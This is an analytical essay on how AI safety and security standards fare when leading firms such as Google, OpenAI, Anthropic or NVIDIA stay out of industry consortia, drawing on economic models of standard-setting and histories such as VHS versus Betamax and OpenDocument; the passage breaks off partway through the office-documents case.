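# What happens to safety standards when the strongest firms stay out of industry consortia

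## The question and the terms it needs

An industry consortium is a group of firms that writes standards or tools together under its own membership rules. In July 2026 the chip designer NVIDIA gathered nearly 40 companies into an AI security consortium, the Open Secure AI Alliance. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, three leading AI model developers, were not among them, as Muncaster reported in *NVIDIA's Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* (2026). By late September the three were planning their own standards body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

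Industry groups often write standards without the leading firm in the market. That firm may still follow the standard, or it may back a rival specification that coexists with the first for years. The standard may also go unused. If a standard for phone connectors fails, the result is mostly wasted money and extra cables. With rules for testing or securing powerful AI models, the firm outside the group may be the one whose conduct matters most. Companies already disagree over participation. In September 2026, Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails, but said the dispute was over "who writes them, who gets to participate" and whose interests they protect, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*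 (2026).

### How a standard comes to bind anyone

In everyday use, a standard is a written specification or rule meant for several organisations to follow. ISO and IEC, two international bodies that publish technical standards, use the word only for a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body", as quoted by HZN, Croatia's national standards body. A specification from NVIDIA's alliance would not qualify, however many companies used it. The glossary in HZN's *Concepts, terms, definitions* also includes a broader term, "normative document", which covers standards, technical specifications, codes of practice and regulations. The everyday sense is close to this broader term and suits AI better, because companies and government institutes write many of the rules for AI outside any recognised body.

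A formal standards body is a recognised organisation with open procedures and national or broad representation, such as ISO or its European counterpart CEN-CENELEC. Its authority rests on consensus. *Governing the Anti-commons* (Simcoe, 2013) quotes the American National Standards Institute's definition of consensus as general agreement, not necessarily unanimity, with a process for trying to resolve objections. International standards also go to a vote. For the joint committee on information technology, ISO/IEC (1994) required approval from at least 75% of the national bodies casting a vote. These rules give no single firm a veto, however large it is, but they also don't oblige a firm that lost the argument to build what the committee agreed on.

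Consortia work outside this system. They choose their own members and usually have a narrower scope, often a single technology. Simcoe observes that small consortia often draw their credibility from firms big enough to put the standard into many products by themselves. Compaq, Intel, IBM and Microsoft were among the original sponsors of the USB connector, and Ericsson, Intel, IBM, Nokia and Toshiba founded the Bluetooth group. He argues that both technologies spread partly because everyone could see from the start that significant manufacturers would use them. In his account, the internet's two main standards groups, the Internet Engineering Task Force and the World Wide Web Consortium, grew out of a quasi-academic setting, and the platform's fast growth then drew in commercial firms. The presence of big firms can therefore be a cause or a result of adoption, and a list of members does not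 show which.

A firm with enough market power can set a standard without going through a committee. It publishes an interface or ships a product, and others conform because they have little choice. Simcoe, citing earlier work with Joseph Farrell, counts this as one of four routes to compatibility. The others are a standards organisation, an open contest between rival technologies (a "standards war"), and converters that let incompatible products work together. A large customer or a government can also play the dominant role.

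Contracts are more binding, but only on the companies that sign them. A company that wants Bluetooth certification must agree to license its relevant patents royalty-free to every other adopter. The consortium behind the HDMI video connector required all implementers to take a paid licence and, by Simcoe's figures, cut the fee from 15 cents to 5 cents a unit for those that used its logo. Membership of a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-funded body that makes and enforces rules for its members, can work in a similar way. The three AI developers modelled their plan on one such body, FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms and is sometimes cited as an example of self-regulation supervised by a government agency. Stan reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) that their plan had no government oversight and that nobody had yet set out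 the new body's enforcement powers.

When a legislature writes a standard's requirements into a statute, or a regulator makes compliance a condition of selling, firms must comply whether or not they agreed to the standard or helped write it.

Some undertakings have none of these supports. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and NVIDIA signed a White House accord on AI safety practices, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe as voluntary in *AISN #83*. Duball's headline calls the commitments "morally binding" (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). A text can also begin as non-binding guidance and gain force later. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, says it does not want to mandate requirements but hopes to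 help establish best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards".

### Plugs and fire exits

A compatibility standard lets products work together, so each adopter gains when others adopt it. For example, when a phone manufacturer uses the common charging plug, its customers can use the cables they already own and chargers they find elsewhere. Each additional manufacturer that uses the plug adds to the supply of compatible cables and chargers. A small company that uses a different plug mostly hurts itself, but a very large one may not, because its customers alone can support a market for special cables.

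A safety standard, which here includes security rules, limits harm, often at a cost to the adopter and with much of the benefit going to others. A factory fire exit, for example, takes up floor space and costs money to build and keep clear, and the people it saves are the workers. The owner gains nothing from the exit in the factory across the road. A competitor that leaves out its exit lowers its costs, and in most years the omission has no visible consequences.

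The contrast affects how much enforcement a standard needs. Economists speak of network effects when a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. Where these are strong, Simcoe explains, a bare endorsement from a standards group may suffice, since each firm expects the others to follow and does best by doing the same. Testing can then be quite informal: vendors bring their products to a "plug fest" and find out whether they work with everybody else's. Where network effects are weaker, groups add certification schemes, often tied to a consumer brand, to give firms another reason to comply. Simcoe is writing about compatibility. A fire exit has next to no network effect, so if his reasoning carries over, safety standards need the added incentives most. (Formal models of those incentives make the point more exactly.)

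Many AI security standards both protect systems and let different tools work together. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* gives two examples, though it doesn't describe them in these terms. Safetensors is a file format for model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. The format guarantees that opening a file cannot run hidden code, and it becomes more useful to each user as more tools can read it. SPIFFE/SPIRE is a set of standards and methods for cryptographically proving the identity of software, such as an AI agent. This protects the system from impostors, and it works only if both ends of a connection accept the same proof of identity.

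Other proposals can give a company less reason to take part. Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* describes the Shared AI Findings Exchange, a draft scheme now open for comment, under which companies would confidentially report AI incidents and near misses. The reports become more useful as more companies contribute. But the contributor bears the work and the risk of embarrassment, while a company that reports nothing can still learn from controls that others develop using the reports. A firm outside the alliance could therefore rationally adopt the file format without taking part in the incident reporting. This makes "AI security standard" too broad a category for predicting what an absent firm will do.

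### Absence and strength

A holdout is a firm that is important to a standard's success but does not join the group writing it or does not adopt the result. A firm can easily join without adopting, or adopt without joining. Most companies that put USB ports on their products did not help design USB, and they are not holdouts in any sense that matters to the user.

A firm can fail to take part in a consortium in four ways, and each calls for a different response. If nobody invited it, an invitation may be enough. If it declined an invitation, presumably after weighing what membership would cost it or oblige it to reveal, then what it stands to gain or lose has to change. A firm may also join and attend meetings but not implement the standard, which is harder to see from outside. In that case, somebody has to check its products or its conduct. A firm that founded a rival group has put money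 and reputation into it, and will probably want something in return for giving it up.

Outsiders often cannot tell whether a firm was shut out or chose to stay out. Muncaster found it unclear why Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were missing from NVIDIA's alliance. Cawley's *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) covered the same launch under a headline saying there was "no room" for them, which implies they were shut out. The position may also have changed since the launch. The alliance now invites industry, researchers and governments to join, and had passed 120 members by early August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). None of the three appears on NVIDIA's longer list of partners. Once membership is open, continued absence looks more like a choice, although a firm might reasonably stay away from a group whose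 founders had already settled its direction.

A firm that stays out of one group may still join others. OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA and Anthropic were all founding members of the Coalition for Secure AI, which launched in July 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and others launch AI cybersecurity consortium* (2024). Microsoft belongs to both current camps. It announced an industry safety body with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in 2023, according to Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, and joined NVIDIA's alliance in 2026.

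"Strongest" also needs defining, because firms can be strong in at least three ways. One is market share, the portion of customers or sales a firm holds. Another is technical capability. A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level of the day, and since that level keeps rising, a firm that stops improving its models can drop out of the category. The third is control of something others need, such as a patent, an app store, a cloud service or a supply of chips. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the strongest firms in capability, are missing from the alliance. NVIDIA is the strongest in control, mainly because most developers train and run their models on its chips, and it is missing from the planned authority.

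Which measure of a firm's strength matters depends on the standard. For a plug or a file format, it is mostly market share, since a firm with many customers brings a large part of the eventual user base with it. A rule about dangerous capabilities has to cover whoever builds the most capable models, even if that company has few customers. A firm that controls an input other firms need can push them to adopt a standard or obstruct one it dislikes.

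### Outcomes, and what to ask of each case

Three outcomes are possible when a holdout matters. For each, we need a sign that an outsider could observe. Press releases are a poor guide because, as Simcoe notes, not all endorsements lead to implementation.

Adoption means that the holdout ends up following the standard, whether or not it ever joins the group. For a compatibility standard, the sign is a product on sale that passes the conformance test or works with other firms' products. For a safety standard, it is a change in conduct that an inspector, auditor or customer can confirm, such as by checking that a required exit exists and its door opens. A group eager to win over a leading firm can write the standard around what that firm already does. This would be a good result for a plug standard, since everyone's devices would then fit together, but with a safety standard the firm would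 comply in full without reducing the danger.

A fork occurs when a rival standard persists alongside the first. Simcoe uses the word more narrowly, for proprietary extensions that stop products for one system from working with another. Suppliers having to support both versions, or businesses selling converters, are signs of a fork. When a safety standard forks, companies can choose between two certificates that cover the same hazard but set different thresholds. Two safety standards of similar strictness may protect people about as well as one, though buyers will struggle to compare them and a firm may choose the easier certificate.

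A standard is irrelevant when it has little effect on practice. This takes more work to establish because the evidence is a lack of effects. Firms behave much as they did before publication, those that endorsed the standard behave much like those that did not, and no contract, test or law refers to it. Results are often mixed, so a single label can mislead, especially for standards that combine compatibility with safety, where a holdout may adopt one part and ignore the rest.

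Four questions make cases from different industries comparable:

1. Who was absent, and in which way? Here the direction of cause needs watching. A leading firm may stay out because it expects the standard to fail, in which case its absence is a symptom of weakness that was already there.
2. What did the absent firm control? A firm with many customers, a necessary patent or the most advanced technology can do different kinds of damage by staying away, and a firm with none of these can do little.
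3. Who could impose a cost on it? A government can legislate, a buyer can refuse to purchase, an insurer can raise a premium or decline cover, and a platform can block a product. Any such action that changes what a holdout gains or loses by staying out is a lever.
4. What happened, and over how many years? A fork in the second year may have turned into adoption by the tenth, and early enthusiasm may have come to nothing. For AI the interval matters in its own right, because a safety rule that wins general acceptance after a decade will have missed many generations of models. NVIDIA's alliance dates only from July 2026, and Stan reported that the three developers hoped to launch their own body by the end of that year or early in 2027.

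## What economic models predict when the leading firm stays out

Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, distinguish three sources of network effects. A telephone becomes more useful as its owner can reach more people. A computer becomes more useful indirectly, because a widely owned machine attracts more software. With cars, the effect comes through repairs. Foreign manufacturers' early sales suffered because buyers knew that fewer mechanics could service the cars. In each case, the benefit depends on how many people own products that work together, whichever company made them. A compatibility standard therefore merges networks, and some firms gain much more from this than others.

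### Why the largest firm gains least from compatibility

In Katz and Shapiro's model, each customer will pay a basic amount for the product, which varies from person to person, plus an extra amount that grows with the expected size of the network. Let A be the highest basic amount anyone would pay, v(y) the extra for a network expected to have y users, and z the industry's total sales. A firm whose network is expected to have y users can charge A + v(y) − z, so a large expected network helps it in the same way as a low production cost. If customers expect one seller to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and that expectation alone can make it dominate, even if a rival's product is identical.

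When all products become compatible, every firm has the same network and the leader loses this advantage. Total sales rise, so customers are better off. But the firms then sell equal amounts, and a firm that was well ahead can lose more from its smaller share than it gains from the bigger market. So firms with large networks or strong reputations tend to oppose compatibility, even where society would benefit. Firms with small networks tend to favour it, sometimes even where it costs more than it is worth.

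Crémer, Rey and Tirole (1999), in *Connectivity in the Commercial Internet*, applied this reasoning to internet backbones, the long-distance networks that carry traffic between smaller providers. The paper was prompted by the proposed merger of WorldCom and MCI, which each owned one of the four largest backbones. They had advised GTE, another backbone owner, on the case. In their model, each backbone has existing customers under contract and competes for new ones. Whichever firm does less to maintain the link between two backbones determines the quality of that link.

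A worse link between the two firms makes the larger firm's service less attractive, because its customers can reach fewer people. But the smaller firm's customers lose more, so the larger firm gains ground among new customers. Crémer and colleagues find that when a good link costs nothing to maintain, the larger firm wants a perfect connection up to a certain difference in size and no connection beyond it.

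Their equations can also describe a leader facing a consortium of two followers. The numbers here are invented. The leader has 40 existing customers, each follower has 10, and the firms compete for up to 100 new customers. With customers counted in hundreds, a firm can charge 1, plus 0.3 times the number of customers its users can reach, minus the number of new customers who buy from any firm. Connecting a new customer costs 0.5. Each firm chooses how many new customers to enrol, given what the others do. The table shows profits from new customers, scaled so that each firm earns 100 if all three products are compatible. The right-hand columns show the results when the leader has 50 existing customers and each follower has 5.

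| | Leader (40) | Each follower (10) | Leader (50) | Each follower (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No common standard | 168 | 14 | 257 | 5 |
| Followers share a standard, leader stays out | 64 | 52 | 179 | 16 |
| All three share a standard | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Neither leader would propose a common standard, since both earn most when there is none. But once the followers have agreed on one, the leader with 40 customers earns 64 outside and would earn 100 inside, so it adopts the standard it had refused to help write. The leader with 50 customers still earns more outside, so the market splits between its system and the followers' standard. A leader's initial refusal is therefore weak evidence that it will stay out. It joins if the followers together build a network large enough that it would earn more inside.

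Payments from the followers could persuade even the larger leader to join. It would lose 157 by moving from no standard to a common one, but the two followers together would gain about 190, enough to compensate it. Katz and Shapiro mention licensing fees as one possible form of payment. They also point out that one firm can build an adapter alone, whereas a joint standard needs the consent of every firm sharing it. In the 1960s, for example, Honeywell wrote a program that let its mainframe computers run software written for IBM's. Followers that can build an adapter may not need the leader's agreement, unless the leader can block them with a patent or by some other means.

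Joining forces can also hurt the followers. Katz and Shapiro show that when some firms make their products compatible, the firms outside usually sell less. But if network effects are strong enough for one firm to take the whole market, customers may expect an outsider to win, and the group's members may be among the firms that shut down.

A leader may also treat some rivals better than others. Crémer and colleagues modeled an internet backbone with half the market and two smaller rivals. The large backbone would lose too much reach if it degraded its links to both rivals, but it could sometimes profit by degrading its link to only one. A leading firm might similarly cooperate with some members of a consortium and cut off others.

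How far these predictions apply to a given market depends on how easily customers can use several networks at once, which economists call multi-homing. In a working paper quoted in *Economides, on the Internet Backbone* (2005), Economides disputed the pessimistic view of backbones, arguing that public protocols, easy entry and multi-homing made it very unlikely that any firm could profit by cutting rivals off. Crémer and colleagues had considered multi-homing and thought it changed little, because a second connection to the dominant network is expensive and one to a small network brings few new contacts. The disagreement is therefore partly about prices, and the answer can differ between industries. Farrell and Klemperer, surveying the wider literature, conclude that firms often profit more when their products are incompatible with those of rivals, especially dominant firms with many existing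 customers, and that firms probably seek incompatibility too often.

### Committees, first movers and converters

Firms that all want compatibility can still disagree about whose technology to use. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) models this as a game between two firms. If they choose different technologies, each earns B. If they choose the same one, each earns C, which is larger, and the firm whose technology won earns an extra D. Both ways of agreeing are stable, because neither firm would switch alone. With B at 2, C at 5 and D at 1, the loser gets 5 and the winner 6, so almost any method of choosing will do. With D at 10, the winner gets 15, and either firm may hold out for a long time, hoping the other gives in. In such a case, a firm that intends to end up with a common standard can stay out of a consortium as a bargaining tactic.

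The four routes to compatibility introduced earlier differ in speed and in their drawbacks. A standards war can be quick, but it strands the losing side's customers, and cautious buyers may wait until it ends, as some did with early DVD players. A standards organisation compares technologies more carefully, but participants can block decisions, which causes delay, and the organisation usually can't enforce the result. A dominant firm can break a deadlock at once, though it may choose the technology that best protects its own position. Converters spare everyone from having to switch, but a firm can degrade or block them, as Nintendo did when Atari built one to play Nintendo games.

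Farrell and Simcoe cite a study that identified 250 compatibility standards in a typical laptop and estimated that 44% came from consortia, 36% from accredited standards bodies and 20% from individual companies. Even a very large computer company therefore depends on many specifications that it did not write alone.

*Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares a committee with a simple market. In a committee, firms talk before making choices they cannot reverse. In the market, they don't talk, and they coordinate only if one firm moves first and the others follow. In the model, committees coordinate more often but more slowly, and they perform better even after accounting for the value of speed. A mixed system, in which firms negotiate but any of them can commit to a technology without waiting for agreement, performs better than the committee alone.

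A leading firm that stays out of the negotiation can still commit to a standard on its own. If the smaller firms are slow to agree, it may ship a product and leave them to follow. The smaller firms can leave it to follow them if they agree early and together have enough customers to matter. Farrell and Simcoe note that a member whose interests change can also leave and start a fork. The remaining members can sometimes use converters to recover part of the lost compatibility.

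Outside intervention can speed up agreement on a standard. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, by Farrell and Simcoe, models agreement as a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give up. Waiting tends to favor the better technology, because the firm that has it has more reason to persist, but it takes time. A neutral party that knows little about the technologies can improve on the result by ending the deadlock. This is one argument for a government or large customer to step in even when it is no better informed than the firms, provided it is neutral.

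### How firms choose certifiers and allies

A firm that wants approval for its technology may have several bodies to choose from. *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) models this choice. The firm picks a certifier, which examines the technology and decides whether to endorse it, perhaps after asking for changes. Users then decide whether to adopt it. A tougher certifier is less likely to approve the technology, but its approval persuades more users.

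Suppose half of all products are safe. A lenient certifier approves every safe product and 80% of the unsafe ones, so it approves 90% of all products, and a certified product has a 56% chance of being safe. A strict certifier approves 80% of safe products and 10% of unsafe ones, so it approves 45% of all products, and a certified product has an 89% chance of being safe. The sponsor chooses the lenient certifier if customers will buy a product with a 55% chance of being safe, but must risk rejection by the strict one if they insist on 80%.

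Lerner and Tirole find that sponsors of more attractive standards choose friendlier certifiers and make fewer concessions to users. A leading firm whose product users already want has little need to persuade them, so it can pass over a strict consortium and seek approval from a body closer to its own views. A less well-known firm may need the strict certificate to convince users. The model offers one reason why standards might split into strict and lenient ones even when nobody disputes the technical facts.

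A standards organisation that is too lenient is no longer useful. *Certifying New Technologies* also models how these organisations balance sponsors against users. In its simplest case, certification works only if the organisation gives enough weight to users' interests, but doing so may put sponsors off. Gandal and Régibeau (2014), in *SSOs*, describe a similar problem with membership rules. Because joining a standards organisation is always voluntary, stricter obligations are likely to keep more firms out, especially those that own relevant patents. A consortium that softens its rules to attract the leader may therefore lose the credibility that made membership valuable.

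Firms also look at who else has joined. Axelrod, Mitchell, Thomas and colleagues (1995), in *Coalition Formation in Standard-Setting Alliances*, studied nine computer companies that in 1988 were choosing between two groups promoting rival versions of the UNIX operating system. Axelrod and his colleagues assumed that a company prefers a large alliance, which is more likely to win, but dislikes sharing one with its rivals, particularly those that sell similar products to the same customers. An arrangement is stable if no company would do better by switching sides.

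Nine companies can split into two groups in 256 ways, including the case where they all join the same one. The two assumptions ruled out nearly all of these, and the method placed most of the companies correctly. AT&T and Sun were on one side, and IBM, Digital and Hewlett-Packard were on the other. The rival groups could form without any deep disagreement about what UNIX should do. A firm may stay out of a consortium because a founder is a close competitor, even if it finds the standard acceptable. In that case, improving the draft standard will not persuade it to join.

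### When compliance costs money and everyone benefits

In these models, firms join a consortium largely because they benefit from a larger network. Simcoe observes that with network effects the most efficient club includes everyone, so the main danger is exclusion. He contrasts this with a shared pasture, where each farmer gains by grazing more animals but the whole group bears the harm. A costly safety rule is closer to the pasture, since each firm would rather leave the expense to the others.

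Scott Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) deals with countries that share a pollution problem and have no higher authority to make them act. An agreement is self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. The members choose whatever is best for them as a group, and they choose again if the membership changes.

In a simplified version of the model, ten equal firms each choose whether to comply with a safety rule. Complying costs a firm 2.5 and gives every firm, itself included, a benefit of 1. A firm that complies alone therefore loses 1.5. If all ten comply, each receives a benefit of 10 and is 7.5 better off after its costs.

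| Firms that comply | Gain to each complying firm | Gain to each firm outside |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 10 | 7.5 | none outside |

Only a three-firm agreement is stable. If one of the three leaves, the other two would lose 0.5 each by continuing, so they stop, and the firm that left gets nothing instead of 0.5. Each member therefore stays. An outsider gets 3 without complying and would get 1.5 as the fourth member, so it stays out. For the same reason, any member of a four-firm agreement would leave, since the other three would continue. Three firms therefore comply and seven benefit without complying. Together the ten gain 22.5, out of a possible 75.

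All seven outsiders would prefer universal compliance, at 7.5 each, to what they have now, but none of them can bring it about by joining. So they may stay out even if they don't doubt the rule or dislike the consortium. Barrett finds that, in general, such agreements can hold many members only when there is little to gain from cooperation. A long list of signatories may therefore mean that the agreement requires very little.

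### When one firm creates most of the hazard

Now suppose that one of the ten firms, the leader, is much more dangerous than the rest. Its compliance is worth 6.4 to every firm, and compliance by each of the nine smaller firms is worth only 0.4, so full compliance is still worth 10 to each firm. Complying still costs each smaller firm 2.5, but it costs the leader 8 because the leader has more to change.

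The leader will not comply on its own, since compliance would cost it 8 and bring a benefit of only 6.4. An agreement among the smaller firms is worthwhile only with at least seven members, because each member's cost is 2.5 and its benefit is 2.4 with six members but 2.8 with seven. Seven is also the stable size. If one member left, the other six would stop complying, and an eighth firm would net 0.7 by joining, compared with 2.8 by staying out. The leader also gets 2.8 from the seven firms' compliance without complying itself, and would net only 1.2 if it complied too.

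An agreement among seven small firms out of ten has more signatories than an agreement among three, but it provides a benefit of only 2.8 to each firm, while the leader alone could provide 6.4. After costs, the industry gains 10.5 from the seven firms' agreement and would gain 56 if only the leader complied. Membership can therefore rise while protection falls, so a consortium that reports its membership should also report how much of the hazard its members account for.

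With the same numbers, pressure would be most effective on the leader, which loses 1.6 by complying, while the other nine firms together would gain 57.6. A fine, a lost contract or a higher insurance premium worth slightly more than 1.6 would change its decision. The other nine could also pay the leader to comply, at less than 0.2 each, although each would prefer the other eight to pay.

The leader's compliance cost matters as much as the leader's size. If the leader could comply for 2.5 like everyone else, it would do so without any agreement, because it would get 6.4 in return. A firm that suffers heavily from its own accidents has good reason to prevent them, so its absence from the consortium would do little harm.

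Both versions assume that the firms themselves benefit from safety. If most of the benefit goes to the public instead, each complying firm in the original example might give every firm, including itself, only 0.2. Even if all ten complied, each would get 2 at a cost of 2.5, so no agreement would form. Universal compliance might still be well worth it for society, but only someone outside the industry would have a reason to insist on it.

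### Weakest links, shared reputations and races

The models so far assume that each firm's precautions add to everyone else's. Jack Hirshleifer's *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983) describes a low-lying island where each resident builds a section of the sea wall. Water comes in over the lowest section, so the height of that section determines how well the whole island is protected. If nine residents build to five metres and one builds to two, the island is protected only to two metres, and the nine have each wasted three metres of building.

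A holdout does the most damage in this case but also has the strongest reason to give in. If the other nine sections are at five metres, the tenth resident's next metre of wall protects the whole island, including his own house, and he can't rely on anyone else to build it. All ten might therefore settle at five metres, but they might also settle at two, because nobody gains by building higher alone. The firms' expectations of the leader can determine which outcome occurs, provided that the leader also depends on the shared protection.

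Hirshleifer's opposite case is the "best shot", where only the greatest single effort counts. If one company publishes a fix for a common software flaw, everyone can use it. A leader that does this outside a consortium protects the members as much as if it had joined. Security work includes both kinds of problem, so a leader's absence can be very harmful for one part of a standard and nearly harmless for another.

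Reputation can also give firms a reason to care about one another's conduct. King, Lenox and Barnett (2002), in *Strategic Responses to the Reputation Commons Problem*, argue that the firms in an industry share a reputation when outsiders can't tell the careful ones from the careless. An accident at one chemical plant then brings suspicion and regulation on all chemical companies. The shared reputation is like a common pasture, because a careless firm keeps the full saving from its carelessness but takes only part of the blame.

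When one firm's accident can damage the whole industry's reputation, firms can try to raise everyone's standards through an industry programme, or they can try to distinguish themselves so that an accident damages only the firm responsible. Small companies may have little choice but to work through the industry body. A famous leader can do either. It has more to lose from a general scandal, which is a reason to join or even found a programme, but it also has the brand and the money to persuade people that it is different. If it can persuade them, it may be better off with a separate standard under its own name than as a member alongside firms it considers careless.

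*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build a powerful AI first. Each team chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that no disaster follows. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 minus e, and a disaster at 0, where e measures enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

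Suppose every firm knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is 0.3 ahead of its nearest rival. If the leader chooses safety level s, the rival can overtake it only by choosing a level below s − 0.3. Winning that way is worth at most s − 0.3 to the rival, while conceding is worth s × (1 − e). The leader can therefore raise its safety level to s = 0.3/e before overtaking becomes worthwhile. With e at 1, the leader stops at 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. With e at 0.5, it can go to 0.6, and the chance falls to 40%. In both cases the leader would like to be safer but holds back because it fears being overtaken.

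Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that additional teams can increase the danger, and that teams behave less safely when they know more about one another's capabilities. Many consortia promote information sharing, which might therefore do harm if it reveals how close the race is. Sharing safety methods or accident reports does not raise the same problem.

The model can be extended to a standard that only the follower has signed. Suppose the standard requires a safety level of at least 0.4, and enmity is at its maximum. The follower can no longer cut its precautions to zero to win, and can overtake only if the leader goes above 0.7. The leader can therefore raise its safety level from 0.3 to 0.7 without being overtaken, which lowers the chance of disaster from 70% to 30%. A consortium of followers could make the leader safer without its signature, but only if the followers can't drop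 the rule when they see a chance to win. If they can, the leader will expect them to and will go back to 0.3.

### What the models predict, and where AI differs

The conditions for the three outcomes differ between models, and some models do not include all three. Barrett's, for example, has only one agreement to join, so a fork cannot occur in it.

| Model | Adoption is likely when | A fork is likely when | Irrelevance is likely when |
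|---|---|---|---|
| Network effects | the followers' combined network threatens the leader | the leader's network is large enough by itself | customers expect the leader to take the whole market |
| Committees and first movers | talks succeed, or someone neutral ends the deadlock | both sides commit to their own technology | talks drag on until the market has moved on |
| Forum shopping | users insist on a strict certificate | strong sponsors can use a friendlier certifier | users do not believe the certificate |
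| Alliances and rivalry | the founders are not the leader's close competitors | close competitors are choosing between two camps | not covered |
| Self-enforcing agreements | the leader's own benefit, plus any penalty it avoids, exceeds its cost | not covered | the members create little of the hazard |
| Weakest link | the leader would suffer too and expects everyone else to comply | not covered, though the lower standard would set the protection | the leader's precautions stay low |
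| Shared reputation | outsiders cannot tell firms apart | the leader can show that it is different | outsiders do not react to accidents |
| AI race | the leader is far ahead, or enmity is low | not covered | the race is close and rivals can abandon the rule |

The network models probably overstate how firmly an AI developer holds its customers. A business can send the same question to models from several companies, and many switch between them by changing a few lines of code. This practice, called multi-homing, weakens the advantage of a large installed base. A leading developer may therefore have less to lose from compatibility in a file format or a method of identifying software agents than a telephone network or an internet backbone had. Data, habits and connected products may still keep customers in place.

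Hidden defection is a bigger problem for the safety models. Barrett's three firms can respond to a defector because they know it has defected. Anyone can test whether a program reads a file format, but outsiders find it much harder to see how carefully a developer guards its model weights or whether it cut a round of testing short. A firm may therefore remain a member in good standing while avoiding most of the cost of compliance. The example also assumes that the remaining members stop complying when one leaves, but a developer that believes its own models are dangerous might well continue. That would be good for safety, but the others would then lose less by leaving.

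The worked examples leave out repeated dealings between firms. A developer that breaks an agreement this year may need its rivals' cooperation next year, so the threat of retaliation could sustain an agreement with more than three members. How many more depends on how much the firms care about later years compared with being first now.

In the race model, there is one finish line and one winner, and each unit of safety reduces speed by a fixed amount. Actual developers release one model after another, and a model in second or fifth place can also cause harm. Some precautions also help sell the product, since a bank will pay for a system that is hard to hijack, so their conflict with speed may be mild. Precautions against rare disasters bring in few customers and can delay a release by months, so the conflict is likely to be sharpest for them.

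Most of these models also have a single leader. In AI, three of the strongest developers stayed out of a consortium led by the firm that controls the supply of chips, and together planned another. This is closer to the two UNIX camps than to one large firm facing many small ones. The outsiders also have to cooperate with each other, and they face the same temptations to leave or comply only in name.

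The models also largely leave out time. Katz and Shapiro's model covers a single period, so the stable agreement of three firms forms immediately. Farrell and Saloner do account for the harm from delay, but they model compatibility standards, where waiting a year is mostly an inconvenience. Waiting for a safety rule does far more harm, so the advantage they found for committees over markets may not hold.

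## Case histories of compatibility standards made without a leading firm

A leading firm and a consortium can take years to settle a dispute. Of the five compatibility disputes below, the quickest took about four years to reach even a partial settlement. The dispute over web pages lasted fifteen years. Apple began supporting the mobile industry's replacement for text messages about sixteen years after the industry took it up. The oldest case is also the simplest, in which an alliance opposed one early leader.

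### Home video

Sony launched its Betamax video recorder in 1975 and had the home market almost to itself for more than a year. Before the launch, it had shown the machine to several companies, including Matsushita (now Panasonic), Matsushita's subsidiary JVC and the American firm RCA, and asked them to adopt the format. But Sony was already preparing to manufacture its design and did not want to change it. JVC carried on with its own format, VHS, and released it in autumn 1976. Neither machine could play the other's tapes.

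*Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics* (Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom, 1992) attributes the success of VHS largely to how JVC and Matsushita dealt with other firms. JVC invited potential partners to suggest improvements and supplied finished machines for them to sell under their own names. Hitachi, Sharp and Mitsubishi joined JVC, while Toshiba, Sanyo and Zenith sided with Sony. The first Betamax tapes ran for one hour and the first VHS tapes for two. RCA wanted a machine that could record a whole American football game, so in 1977 Matsushita built it a version of VHS that could record for four hours.

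Betamax accounted for most of the recorders made up to 1977, then fell behind VHS in 1978. Its sales kept rising until the mid-1980s because the whole market was growing fast, which may have hidden from Sony how badly the format was doing. Sony began making VHS machines in 1988.

Sony's lead consisted of a head start and a good reputation, and its rivals needed neither. Few households owned a recorder in 1977, so Sony lacked the large base of existing customers that makes staying apart worthwhile in the network model, and almost all potential customers had yet to choose a format. Distributors and shoppers, rather than any government, forced Sony to yield. Rental shops later added to the pressure by stocking more VHS tapes as more of their customers came to own VHS machines. The longer recording time might have won the contest for VHS even with fewer allies, but the two explanations are hard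 to separate because an ally asked for the four-hour machine.

### Office documents

OASIS, a consortium that writes data formats, published the OpenDocument format for text documents, spreadsheets and presentations in May 2005. The format was based on that of OpenOffice, a free rival to Microsoft Office. Microsoft was a member of OASIS but did not take part in the committee that wrote OpenDocument. Microsoft controlled the programs that most offices used and the format of the billions of files they had already saved, and it was preparing its own new format, Office Open XML.

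Massachusetts became the first large buyer to take a side on 21 September 2005, when it decided that its executive agencies must save office documents with software that supported either OpenDocument or Adobe's PDF. No other jurisdiction in the world had made such a rule, according to the *Consortium Standards Bulletin* of September 2005. The analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2005) thought losing the state as a customer would hardly affect Microsoft's finances. But if other governments copied the rule, companies that worked with them might also have to adopt alternatives to Office.

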